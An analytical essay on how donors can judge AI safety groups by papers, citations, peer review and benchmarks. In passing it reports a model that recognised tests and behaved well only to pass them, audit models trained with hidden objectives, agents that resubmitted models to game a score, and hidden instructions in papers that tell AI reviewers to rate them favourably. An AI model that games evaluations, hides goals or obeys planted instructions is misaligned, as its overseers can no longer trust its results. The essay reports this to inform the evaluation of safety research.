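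By this benchmark, six researchers should publish 6 to 12 papers in two years. A group can move from one end of that range to the other by counting workshop papers or by leaving managers out of the headcount. The benchmark therefore can't distinguish a good group from an average one, but it can identify a group far outside the range, such as six people who publish nothing.

A count also gives every paper the same weight. Logical induction and the much easier asymptotic convergence paper each add one to MIRI's total. The convergence paper and *Inductive Coherence* count as two, although MIRI thought of them as one result.

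Another forum user thought the critic was using the wrong measure for a group like MIRI. He would ask a trusted, highly knowledgeable researcher whether the work looked sensible and was making some progress, even if only by finding out what doesn't work. The critic asked why he would rely on one expert when two or three would be less likely to share a bias. That was a good question because a single reviewer's opinion had contributed so much to Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant.

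### Riedel and Deibel's database

Riedel and Deibel (2020) made a much larger count in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, partly to help donors assess safety organisations. They tried to find every paper, book and report on the safety of transformative AI (TAI) that 17 organisations had produced since 2016, and collected about 360, including work on governance and forecasting as well as technical research.

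Riedel and Deibel then totalled the papers and citations for each organisation. If two organisations had supported a paper, each got half the credit, because the researchers had no practical way to find out which had contributed more. The largest producers of technical work included DeepMind, OpenAI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Citation totals were so unequal that Riedel and Deibel had to draw an enlarged chart to make the smaller ones visible. They warned that the drawbacks of measuring research this way were "massive".

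A donor could have used Riedel and Deibel's database to argue that the field was shrinking or that it was growing. The organisations' technical papers fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020, a drop of almost a third. When Riedel and Deibel included papers from everyone else, the total fell only from 92 to 82. When they included blog posts, it rose from 125 to 161. They could not say whether the pandemic had slowed research, whether they had missed recent papers, or whether researchers had started posting their work online instead.

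MIRI's entry is misleading in a different way. Apart from some blog posts, the only papers the database listed for it in 2020 were several years old. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which Soares wrote with Ben Levinstein, had been available since at least 2017 but counted as a 2020 paper because a journal published it that year. MIRI would have published just as little if its private programme had been going well, so the low count was not an early warning that the programme was failing.

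Much of the field's research is also on websites that no citation index covers. Riedel reported that the database contained 358 web items, 161 of them from the AI Alignment Forum, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Riedel and Deibel had collected web items haphazardly, so these figures do not show what share of safety research appears outside journals. Still, someone who counts only formal papers will miss a large part of what some groups produce.

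A company's published papers may be a biased sample of what its researchers have found. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a Transformer news article about the field's separation from academia, includes a former OpenAI employee's account of how the company reviewed research before publication. Policy, communications and legal staff searched drafts for unflattering implications, and most of their comments were about appearances. The employee said this affected which projects people were willing to start. A former OpenAI researcher said the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. These accounts come from former staff and may be inaccurate, and other companies may behave differently.

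### Which papers count as safety research

Comparing safety groups by their papers requires deciding which papers are about safety. Jacob Steinhardt, one of Open Philanthropy's advisers in 2016, objected to the database's choices. It included *AugMix* but left out another paper from the same year by the same first author, Dan Hendrycks, which had four times as many citations and would easily have topped the list for 2019. Of the two, only *AugMix* had co-authors at DeepMind, one of the 17 organisations. Steinhardt worried most about junior PhD students, whose work readers of the database might never see.

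Riedel answered that the database favoured safety organisations because they could send in a list of their papers, while there was no efficient way to find everyone else's. Riedel also thought that Hendrycks's papers barely qualified, since people would probably have written them even if nobody had worried about transformative AI.

Steinhardt then gave the example of verification, which means proving that a neural network will behave as intended across a range of inputs. He expected that if a few people at MIRI had worked on it and academics had ignored them, their papers would have qualified. But two early papers had persuaded many academics to take up the subject, and Riedel was inclined to leave such work out. By this rule, a group could lose credit because its research had interested other people.

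Riedel admitted that MIRI's papers might have got in because they would have stated a connection to safety, which a non-expert could recognise but not check. The consistent answer was to exclude both. Riedel would have liked to include important papers with a less direct connection to safety, but could not tell from an abstract which ones were important, and was running the database as a side project. An expert has to decide which papers belong in such a database before counting them becomes easy.

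### Citations

One forum user who was planning a review of safety organisations thought citations were a good proxy for a paper's impact. They are easy to measure and reflect how much other researchers engage with the work, at least when nobody has made a separate effort to bring it to decision-makers' attention. The user also thought it extremely valuable to interest the wider machine learning community in safety, and citations show whether a group is succeeding.

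This is a good argument when a group's theory of change depends on other researchers using its work, because citations roughly measure that step. The measure is rough because a researcher may cite a paper to criticise it or just to show familiarity with the subject. Riedel and Deibel compared highly cited papers to popular topics on Twitter, which are the most discussed but not usually the most important. Citations also miss some uses, since a developer who uses a group's method inside a company has no reason to cite it.

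Citations also depend on how fast a subfield is growing. Suppose researchers publish 20 papers on a topic one year, and every paper on the topic two years later cites five of them. If the topic still attracts 20 papers a year, the original papers receive an average of 5 citations each from the new ones. If the topic has become fashionable and attracts 200, the original papers receive an average of 50 each, even though they are no better.

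Interpretability has recently become fashionable in this way. Transformer reports that Hendrycks, who now directs the Center for AI Safety, called the interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. If he is right, a grantmaker who judges interpretability groups by their citations is partly measuring the effect of earlier grants.

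Early citation counts may undervalue new ideas most. In *Bias Against Novelty in Science* (2017), Wang, Veugelers and Stephan called a paper novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had combined. They found that highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited in their first few years, but more likely to be in the long run. A funder who checks citations when a three-year grant ends may therefore be checking too early. However, most papers with few citations after three years are not major work that has been overlooked, and a group can't use this finding to show that its own papers are.

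Citations per dollar can rank two groups in the wrong order. Suppose that Group A and Group B each spend $2 million over three years on lie detectors for language models. Group A releases a large dataset of simple true and false statements, which collects 600 citations because researchers cite it when they test new detectors on it. Group B shows that the most popular kind of detector stops working once a model has learned to evade it, and two developers drop their plans to rely on that kind. Group B's forum post and short workshop paper on this result collect 40 citations. Group A gets 15 times as many citations per dollar, although its dataset reveals little about how detectors perform on questions that people cannot check, and Group B has prevented two developers from making a serious mistake.

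An evaluator could try to correct the ranking by comparing each result with others of its kind. If similar datasets average 500 citations and similar workshop papers average 10, Group A has 1.2 times the average and Group B has 4 times, which correctly ranks Group B first. But the evaluator had to decide what counts as similar, and comparing both groups with the average paper on lie detectors would have put Group A first again. Choosing a good comparison requires some understanding of the research, and the evaluator had hoped to rank the groups without it.

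### Acceptance by a peer-reviewed conference

When a conference accepts a paper, a few people who know the subject have read it and thought it good enough. How much acceptance shows depends on whether other reviewers would have agreed. NeurIPS, one of the leading machine learning conferences, has tested this twice by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first test as program chairs in 2014 and revisited it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues reported a larger test from 2021, when the conference received more than 9,000 submissions, in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

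| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that both committees considered | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| The same figure if committees had chosen at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about 50% | about 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

So in both years, a second committee would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. Acceptance was still some evidence of quality as reviewers see it. In 2021, a paper that one committee accepted had about a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 15% for a paper that the first committee rejected.

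The 2014 test used a small sample, and Cortes and Lawrence thought the true overlap between two lists of accepted papers could range from about 40% to just over 60%. In the 2021 test, some authors put more effort into answering whichever committee seemed more favourable, which may have affected the results.

Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the inconsistency to differences of opinion. They used a model in which the score that reviewer $j$ gives to paper $i$ has three parts:

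$$y_{ij}=f_i+b_j+\epsilon_{ij}$$

Here $f_i$ is the part of the score on which all the paper's reviewers agree, $b_j$ is how generous the reviewer is in general, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. The variances of the three parts were estimated at 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After an adjustment for generosity, the agreed part accounts for $1.28/(1.28+1.27)$, or about 50%, of the variation in scores, and personal opinion accounts for the rest.

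Stricter selection would not have made the two 2021 committees agree more. If they had accepted only the papers they chose for talks and other special recognition, one would have accepted 29 and the other 25, and only 3 papers would have been accepted by both. This is a reason for donors to be careful about giving a group extra credit for these honours.

Luck matters most for small groups. If a group submits four papers a year and each has an even chance of acceptance, it will have at most one accepted in about 31% of years and at least three in another 31%. One group can therefore easily look successful while an equally good one looks unsuccessful.

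### Whether reviewers recognise important work

Luck in peer review evens out over many papers, but a consistent bias does not. Cortes and Lawrence pointed out that two committees would agree perfectly if both chose papers by the number of references, and both would be wrong. They also saw some value in inconsistent mistakes, which stop one kind of paper from being rejected every time.

To see whether reviewers had recognised influential work, Cortes and Lawrence looked up the 2014 papers on a citation index seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, they found no significant correlation between review scores and citations (0.05, where 1 is a perfect match). Among 680 rejected papers they could trace, they found a weak correlation of 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded that reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers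 and poor at identifying good ones. Part of the difference between the two correlations may arise because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, which leaves little variation to correlate with citations. Cortes and Lawrence warned employers to be very wary of judging individual researchers by how many papers they have at top conferences, and the warning also applies to donors.

Publication venues may be consistently biased against safety research of MIRI's kind. Riedel later became a managing editor of a planned journal for alignment research. In *An Alignment Journal*, he and MacKinlay say that theoretical work often doesn't suit machine learning conferences, for example because it does not improve a score on a widely accepted benchmark, and that some topics lack suitable reviewers. They are founding the journal to fill this gap, so they have a reason to emphasise it. *The Case for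 a Journal of AI Alignment* makes a similar complaint and gives *Logical Induction* as an example of a paper that is hard to publish in traditional venues. Yet MIRI did get part of that work into a conference. A group with several results of that quality should usually be able to get at least one accepted, even if each is more likely to be rejected.

Both NeurIPS tests took place before the release of ChatGPT, and reviewing may have become less reliable since 2021. Transformer reports that overworked reviewers increasingly use the chatbot to do their reviews. ICML, another major machine learning conference, condemned the practice in an extended ethics statement and banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers that tell a language model to review them favourably. Nobody has shown how much this has affected which papers are accepted, but a donor can no longer assume that an expert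 read an accepted paper closely.

Conferences are also slow by the field's standards. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, another safety group, said that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before the conference. An evaluator who waits for acceptances will therefore learn about a group's work later than most of the group's peers.

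A decision to accept or reject a paper also hides most of what its reviewers thought. *An Alignment Journal* describes a plan to publish each accepted paper with a reviewer's short assessment of its strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work. The founders tested the idea with paid reviewers at a conference in 2025, at a cost of about $850 per paper. A donor could learn much more from such an assessment than from acceptance alone. But authors who dislike the assessment will be able to withdraw their paper, so the harshest assessments may never be published.

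### Choosing problems because they will publish

Researchers know which of their results will publish easily. During MIRI's 2016 fundraiser, Rob Bensinger said that only one of the papers MIRI had offered Open Philanthropy was written with publication and academic outreach in mind. He thought another line of work, *Optimal Predictors*, was useful research but not very useful for building academic relationships. He said MIRI planned to publish more in leading venues, but that it would be better off at a university if it wanted academia's pressure to publish.

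A group that expects donors to count its papers has a reason to choose more publishable projects. The lie-detector group might spend its next year adding a benchmark to a mediocre method, because a conference is more likely to accept that than a careful account of why three methods failed. Its publication record would improve while its research got worse, and a donor who looked only at the record would give it more money.

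The critic of Open Philanthropy's grants answered this by distinguishing between asking a group to publish as much as possible and asking it to publish at least some papers in good venues. A group that only has to meet a low minimum can do so with one or two results and spend the rest of its time on whatever it thinks matters most. The temptation to publish more grows when donors rank groups against each other, because then every additional paper helps.

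### The case for using the metrics anyway

Peer reviewers usually have no stake in the safety group whose work they review. In 2021, NeurIPS hid authors' names from reviewers, so they could not easily favour a group for its reputation or penalise it for its views about extinction. Few other judges of safety research are as independent. Transformer describes a small community in which funders, researchers and company staff are often former colleagues, friends or partners, and warns that its members may mistake shared opinions for truth.

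Outsiders can notice things that such a community misses. Researchers in natural language processing have complained that newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing methods because they do not engage with mainstream academic venues. Other critics have compared studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, to the attempts 50 years ago to teach language to apes. They think that safety researchers, like the ape researchers, may read too much into behaviour that fits what they already believe. In the 2021 NeurIPS test, the two committees sometimes disagreed because one had found closely related earlier work, a faulty proof or a flawed method that the other had missed. Peer review does not catch such faults reliably, but a group that never submits its work gives outsiders fewer chances to find them.

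The metrics are also easy to check. When the forum critic wrote that MIRI had published nothing at a prestigious conference, Lewis could correct the claim by looking at MIRI's website. Nobody outside Open Philanthropy could check the unnamed researcher's praise, which led to the 2017 grant.

A dispute about AI Safety Camp, a programme where newcomers do research projects in teams, shows how papers can serve as evidence without being the goal. A critic said that all but two of the papers on the camp's list dated from 2021 or earlier. One of the two had appeared in a second-tier journal and the other at a NeurIPS workshop. The critic used publication as evidence to avoid relying on their own possibly biased judgement, and saw peer review as a basic check that work is new, clearly written and of a minimum quality.

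One of the organisers replied that the camp did not try to get papers into selective venues, and that most groundbreaking safety research had first appeared outside peer-reviewed journals. The organiser still treated papers as part of a "sanity check" on past camps, and would have been concerned if later camps had led to relatively fewer papers, grants and jobs than earlier ones.

This use of the metric is sensible because papers are more informative when nobody has been trying to produce them, and because the organiser proposed to compare the camp with its own past, which avoids many of the problems of comparing different subfields. But by the critic's count, the number of papers had fallen. There may be an innocent explanation, since recent projects have had less time to reach a journal. The organiser also pointed to about 50 research outputs, including forum posts. Still, the organiser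 had said that a fall would be concerning, so the camp owed its donors that explanation.

Publication metrics can also reveal an unproductive group. Suppose Group C has ten researchers and has spent $6 million over four years on tools for monitoring AI systems. It says it will reduce risk by getting other researchers to adopt these tools. It has published two papers, but would have published 20 at even the lower end of Lewis's benchmark. Those two papers have six citations, four of them by the group's own staff, which leaves two independent citations, or about 0.3 per million dollars. Group D has spent $1.5 million over the same four years on the same kind of tool for the same audience, and has 90 independent citations, or 60 per million dollars.

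Few of the earlier excuses are available to Group C. The two groups work in the same subfield, so its size cannot explain the gap, and a difference of this size is too large to put down to a few unlucky reviews. Group C also chose a theory of change in which other researchers have to use its work. A donor might think that a productive group of this kind would have such a poor record 3% of the time, and an unproductive one 40% of the time. Starting from a credence of 50% that Group C is productive, the donor should now hold

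$$P(\text{productive}\mid\text{record})=\frac{0.03}{0.03+0.40}\approx 7\%$$

The donor should not lower its rating of Group C again for having few papers, citations and acceptances, because a group that publishes almost nothing will have few of all three. Group C could still restore its reputation by showing that several companies use its tools privately, which would take one email from each company.

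Groups that publish little do not always have a principled reason. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in 2023 that safety researchers outside academia tended to tell him they published little because everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, because they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, or because they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them. These reasons may all be true, but none gives a donor another way to check the work. MIRI's published list of open problems gave donors such a way for agent foundations.

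## Progress judged by benchmarks and proxy tasks

Groups that work on existing AI models can check their progress by trying a method on a real model and seeing how well it works, which MIRI's mathematicians could not do. They usually do this with a proxy task, a measurable problem that stands in for a target nobody can measure directly, and compare methods by their scores on it. A task that many groups share, with a fixed scoring rule, is called a benchmark.

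The lie-detector group cannot test its detector on a future system that deceives people about things they cannot check, so it can instead train a present-day model to hide a fact that the researchers know. It can then count how many of the model's false answers the detector catches while wrongly flagging at most 5% of the true ones. Suppose the detector catches 70%, and an ordinary chatbot asked to read the same answers and guess which are false catches 68%. A donor would learn that the detector adds almost nothing on this task, which a citation count would not have shown. The donor still wouldn't know whether hiding a planted fact is anything like the lying that the group ultimately wants to catch.

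### Scoring alignment audits

An alignment audit is an investigation of an AI system for harmful goals or habits that its ordinary behaviour may not reveal. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and had four teams of researchers investigate it without knowing what the objective was. Sam Marks, who works on auditing at the company, thought that exercises like this could give the field a measure of progress. Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, proposed that an auditing researcher's job is to build tools that make an AI auditor succeed more often on a standard set of test models. The procedure would be:

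1. Researchers train a model with a flaw that they know about. They call it a model organism, after the animals that biologists study.
2. An AI agent investigates the model with a set of tools, without being told the flaw.
3. The researchers repeat this many times and record how often the agent finds the flaw.
4. They add or remove one tool and do it all again.

An AI agent can take the same test repeatedly, unlike human auditors who have learned the answer, because each run starts with no memory of earlier ones.

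Marks wanted auditing to resemble the parts of machine learning where researchers agree on a number that measures progress. People who design model architectures, for example, try to improve how well a model predicts text for a given amount of computing power. He blamed the lack of such a number for several of the safety field's problems. Researchers can't tell which lines of work are making progress, so they argue about them. They defer to a few senior people, who disagree with each other and may be wrong. The main feedback on a project is how well other people receive the finished paper.

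One of Marks's examples was model diffing, which looks for differences between two versions of a model. Researchers usually judge a diffing technique by whether the differences it finds look real. Marks would give the technique to an auditing agent and see whether the agent more often discovers, for example, that a model trained on insecure code has become broadly hostile. A funder could then use the same score to compare model diffing with a different kind of technique.

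The score needs many runs to be reliable. If the agent finds the flaw in 10 of 20 runs without a tool (50%) and in 12 of 20 with it (60%), the difference could easily be chance, since a useless tool would produce a lead at least that large about 32% of the time. Fabien Roger, who commented on the post, thought that gains of this size mattered little. He expected most techniques to score close to 0% or 100% on any given model, so the valuable ones would obviously help a great deal. Marks took the smaller differences more seriously.

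Marks admitted that the field did not yet have enough good test models. For open-ended audits it had one, which Anthropic's team had used both to develop its agents and to evaluate them, so the results may have overstated the agents' ability. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a project that Marks worked on, has since released 56 models with hidden behaviours such as flattery, secret loyalties, or opposition to AI regulation. None of them reveals its behaviour when asked. The team compared 13 sets of tools and found that some tools which produced accurate evidence on their own did not help the agent, which might ignore the evidence or draw the wrong conclusion from it. Testing each tool separately would have missed this useful result. The result also means that a tool may score low because of the agent using it, and that a better agent might do well with the same tool.

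### Whether a shared score would mislead the field

In the comments under *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Richard Ngo strongly disagreed with the proposal. He argued that great scientific advances introduce new concepts that nobody can compare with the old ones on a single scale, and that the bigger the advance, the harder it is to say beforehand which problems it should solve. He thought that if physicists after Galileo had agreed to improve some number, they would have missed most of the later progress, because they had no idea which number to choose.

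Ngo also thought that Marks was trying to remove something valuable, the judgment of research quality. He considered this the core skill of a good scientist and thought young researchers should develop it by disagreeing with one another and following their own bets. He wanted them to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else does. He believed that a bad metric is worse than none, and that researchers who spend their time improving a proxy someone else designed may stop asking whether it is a good one.

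Marks agreed about bad metrics, but said that he was proposing one particular measure, after a lot of thought, and that Ngo had not explained what was wrong with it. He also argued that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to prove an insight is real. Atomic physicists did this in 1945, when they produced a far bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible.

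Marks has the stronger argument about auditing, since Ngo's examples are about science in general. But Ngo also worried about how a whole field behaves once it has a number to improve. Marks pointed out that people who train language models rarely waste time gaming their own measure. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a company that games its measure ends up with a worse product and soon finds out, while a safety group that games an audit score might not find out until the audit misses something dangerous.

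Ngo's alternative doesn't help a donor much, because if judging research is a skill, a donor who lacks it still has to choose an expert who has it. Another commenter argued similarly that when a claim is hard to verify, only people who could have produced the research themselves can check it, and everyone else has to rely on reputation. The commenter therefore favoured anything that made alignment research easier to verify.

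Other readers criticised Marks's score directly. Ryan Greenblatt's largest concern was that the test models would differ from the systems that worried him most. Present-day models are bad at keeping secrets, so an auditor can often catch them by questioning them in enough ways, but he did not expect that to work on the most dangerous systems. Another reader said that even if auditors found every planted flaw, they would have little reason to trust a new model that passed, because a capable system might hide its flaws where the auditors could not look.

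Marks had raised part of this problem himself. If all the evidence comes from planted flaws, researchers may develop techniques that work only on them. He suggested also using released models whose problems the public later discovered, such as a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered its users. But nobody has a complete list of a real model's flaws, so it is hard to tell whether an auditor has missed any.

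### Google DeepMind's proxy tasks

In late 2025 Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up on fully reverse-engineering neural networks. The team's statement, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, says that the team and other groups had made disappointing progress, and that it is easy to do research that makes no real progress. The team now connects each project to a larger goal in three steps. It starts with a theory of change, such as being able to evaluate how well future models are aligned. It then picks a "North Star", a smaller goal that would help, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested. Last, it finds a proxy task on a current model, such as suppressing that behaviour in a model that already shows it.

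The researchers check a proxy task by asking whether success on it would make them believe they were closer to the North Star. If it would not, they need another task. They also warn against optimising any task too hard. Their example is a lie detector that catches only models that write something like "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but fail on a model that was deceiving people strategically.

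The team learned this from its own work on sparse autoencoders, tools meant to break down a model's internal activity into many separate concepts. For much of 2024 its researchers judged these tools by how accurately they could rebuild the original activity from only a few concepts at a time. New designs improved the accuracy, but the researchers did not know how accurate a tool had to be before it was useful. They felt that six months of this work had taught them little about whether sparse autoencoders were a sound idea.

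The team learned far more by testing sparse autoencoders on a practical task. They had predicted that a classifier built on the concepts these tools find would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary classifier, but this was mostly false. The tools were still good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's internal record of which people and places it has information about. The team concluded that sparse autoencoders were useful, but not useful enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them.

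The statement's main example of good work comes from Anthropic. When the company ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of internal activity connected with the thought of being tested, subtracted it as the model ran, and saw bad behaviour in about 8% of cases. They had derived the pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and it worked at least as well as anything found with sparse autoencoders. The subtraction itself might have made the model behave badly. Nanda's team did not think so, but said any such study has to rule this out.

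The approach has some support outside the company. Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, also argue that people should judge interpretability by the decisions and interventions it makes possible. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work in the pragmatic style.

Leo Gao defended the older goal a few days later. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he wrote that researchers had made plenty of progress towards simple, faithful descriptions of what happens inside networks, and that such understanding makes it much easier to find out why a model behaves as it does. A commenter asked in *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* what the pragmatic work would achieve as a whole. Complete understanding might let researchers guarantee that an AI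 system was reporting its beliefs honestly, but the commenter could not see how a collection of useful tools would make as much difference. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* tries to combine the two approaches, arguing that each gets something right and misses something.

Ngo also objected that nobody could have written a theory of change for the most important discoveries, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had invented them. He feared that a goal like stopping models from noticing tests could drift into producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. Rohin Shah replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, and that several such methods could be enough to prevent a catastrophe, though people might not know in advance that they would be. Ngo wants research whose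 success people could recognise beforehand, so he and Shah disagree about what the target should be, and no benchmark result would settle that.

The history of sparse autoencoders supports both sides. Nanda's team uses it to argue for proxy tasks, because those tasks exposed a weakness that months of other work had not. But during those months the researchers had also been improving a precise score that rose steadily and meant very little, which is what Ngo says happens when a field organises itself around a metric. The team got out of this problem by asking what the score was for.

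### When a safety score rises with capability

A safety benchmark can also mislead because more capable models do better on almost every test. Suppose a company's new model gives fewer false answers than its old one. The company's safety researchers may have made it more honest, or it may know more. *Safetywashing* (2024) describes a way to measure this problem for a given benchmark. An evaluator measures the general capability of many models on tests of knowledge and reasoning, then checks how closely their scores on the safety benchmark follow their capability scores.

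A simple version uses ranks. If $n$ models have no tied scores, and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s rank on capability and its rank on the safety benchmark, the correlation is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's rank correlation equals 1 when two rankings are identical and is close to 0 when they are unrelated. For example, if five hypothetical models, listed in order of capability, rank 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 on a truthfulness test, the squared differences between the two rankings add up to 2 and the correlation is 0.9. If they rank 3, 1, 5, 2, 4 on a test of resistance to misuse, the squared differences add up to 14 and the correlation is 0.3. A company could raise its truthfulness score just by building a bigger model, but that would be a much less dependable way to raise its misuse-resistance score.

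*Safetywashing* applied the idea to dozens of models and found that many safety benchmarks were highly correlated with general capability and with the amount of computing power used in training. The title, a play on "greenwashing", refers to the danger that developers can present ordinary capability gains as advances in safety. The paper proposes that safety research should pursue goals that are measurably distinct from general capability.

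If the correlation is high, developers will probably improve the property anyway, so a donor should not credit a safety group when the score rises from one generation of models to the next. The property can still be important, since people are safer if a medical chatbot makes fewer false claims, whatever the reason. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark measures anything useful, because a test that gave random marks would also have a correlation near zero. The method is also of little use for judging an experiment in which a group trains the same model with and without its technique, because the starting capability is the same in both cases.

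The models in that study are now at least two years old, and later evidence is mixed. Some newer benchmarks seem to be free of the problem. MASK, a 2025 honesty test, pressures a model to contradict beliefs it has already stated. A research proposal reproduced in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) cites the MASK study as finding that larger models were no more honest, while an instruction to be honest raised scores by about 9 to 12 points. A higher score on this test is therefore better evidence that someone has done something about honesty. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 case is more worrying, because a new ability to recognise tests appears to have improved the model's safety score without making it any safer. An evaluator who knew only that the score had improved could have wrongly concluded that the model was safer.

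### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner wanted to know whether AI agents could improve safety scores by themselves. They did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic and published it in August 2026. They later gave it the more cautious title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten failures that other researchers had already studied widely:

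| Failure | What the tests penalise |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Obeying a harmful request because of a trick in its wording |
| Prompt injection | Following instructions hidden in a document or tool output |
| Power seeking | Acting covertly or harmfully to gain an advantage |
| Deception | Saying under pressure what the model knows to be false |
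| Hallucination | Making claims that a source does not support |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the answer |
| Privacy violation | Revealing personal information where it does not belong |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a measure of success against the user's real wishes |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing |

Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and wrote it up before seeing any results. Another AI system checked the code, then the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the model. The agents could see and build on one another's results.

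Each failure had three to five benchmarks for the agents to improve. If the original model scored $s^0_b$ on benchmark $b$ and the trained model scored $s_b$, the method had closed this fraction of the gap to a perfect score of 1:

$$c_b=\frac{s_b-s^0_b}{1-s^0_b}$$

The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which is the $n$th root of the product of all $n$ fractions. If a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 33% but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore could not succeed by improving results on only the easy tests. For each failure, Chen and colleagues also withheld one benchmark from the agents, and they used another AI system to question the trained models in scenarios it made up.

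For all ten failures, the agents' best method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. When Chen and colleagues let the agents optimise a single benchmark, the gains did not generalise. These results are good evidence that the agents had changed how the models behaved, at least in situations similar to the tests.

The improvements came with a loss of general capability that the study's pass mark mostly hid. A method passed unless the trained model became clearly worse at general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions, but the samples were so small that only a drop of about 11 to 13 points would count as clear. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten failures, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points, and every method still passed. The original version's opening summary said the methods "largely" preserved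 general capability, but its conclusion left out "largely". Chen and colleagues added the word to the conclusion when they revised the study.

The agents also cheated occasionally. Monitoring caught 39 cases among 1,601 methods, and in 26 of them an agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of scoring higher by chance. None of these became a reported result, though Chen and colleagues noted that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

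### The comparison with 28 human researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people to propose methods for the same benchmarks. All had worked in technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one or more of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours each and produced 30 ideas, which covered seven of the failures. On all seven, the best automated method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

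This doesn't show that the agents were better researchers, because they could try something, look at the score and try again, while the people wrote down one idea and never saw how it performed. For deception, the best human and automated ideas had nearly the same core, which was to train the model to answer under pressure as it would without it. They differed mainly in their refinements, and the people had no chance to refine theirs. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, so the agents had very little to beat.

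The agents also had more chances to score well by luck, because their result for each failure was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 methods were equally good and each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top one would score about 8 points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledged this bias and did not treat the result as a direct comparison. They also accepted that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better than their volunteers.

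In a second, more informative experiment, Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well. So for these failures, an experienced person's advice about which method to try first seems to have added little. But both groups had access to the same published research, so they still relied on human ideas.

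### Choosing what to score when progress is cheap

Each of these automated researchers costs about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid their human participants $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost $960, plus training hardware. A safety group could once have presented a large improvement on a public sycophancy benchmark as a good year's work, but such an improvement is now much weaker evidence of the group's ability.

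Suppose a donor used to think that a strong group had a 60% chance of reporting such an improvement and a weak group had a 15% chance. If the donor was initially 50% confident that the group was strong, seeing the result would have raised that confidence to 80%. If agents now raise the chances to 90% and 80%, the same result raises it only to about 53%. The main remaining difference between the two groups is whether they picked a benchmark that matters.

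This supports the inference that when progress is easier to make, whoever chooses the score does more of the judging. In the study, people made almost all the choices about scoring. They selected the ten failures, read examples from each benchmark before admitting it, decided how to combine the scores, and set the capability check, which allowed the declines in instruction-following. Chen and colleagues similarly recommend that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the results. They also point out that agents have nothing to work on when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

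*Automated alignment is harder than you think (2026)* argues that even if no AI system sabotages the research, automated work could look convincing and contain serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The danger is greatest in tasks whose answers nobody can reliably check. Chen and colleagues avoided such tasks by using benchmarks to decide whether a method worked. But somebody still has to judge whether a benchmark for deception captures the kind that would be dangerous, which is difficult because there is no benchmark for checking that judgement.

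The inference has limits. Chen and colleagues never varied who chose the benchmarks, so their experiment doesn't show how much a better choice would have helped. Progress is also quick and inexpensive only for some failures. The failures they studied could be measured after half an hour of training, but a problem that appears only after an AI system has worked for several days would need long, expensive runs, and skill in designing methods would still matter a lot. People may also not remain the only ones choosing scores. Chen and colleagues suggest building a system that turns a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test for it.

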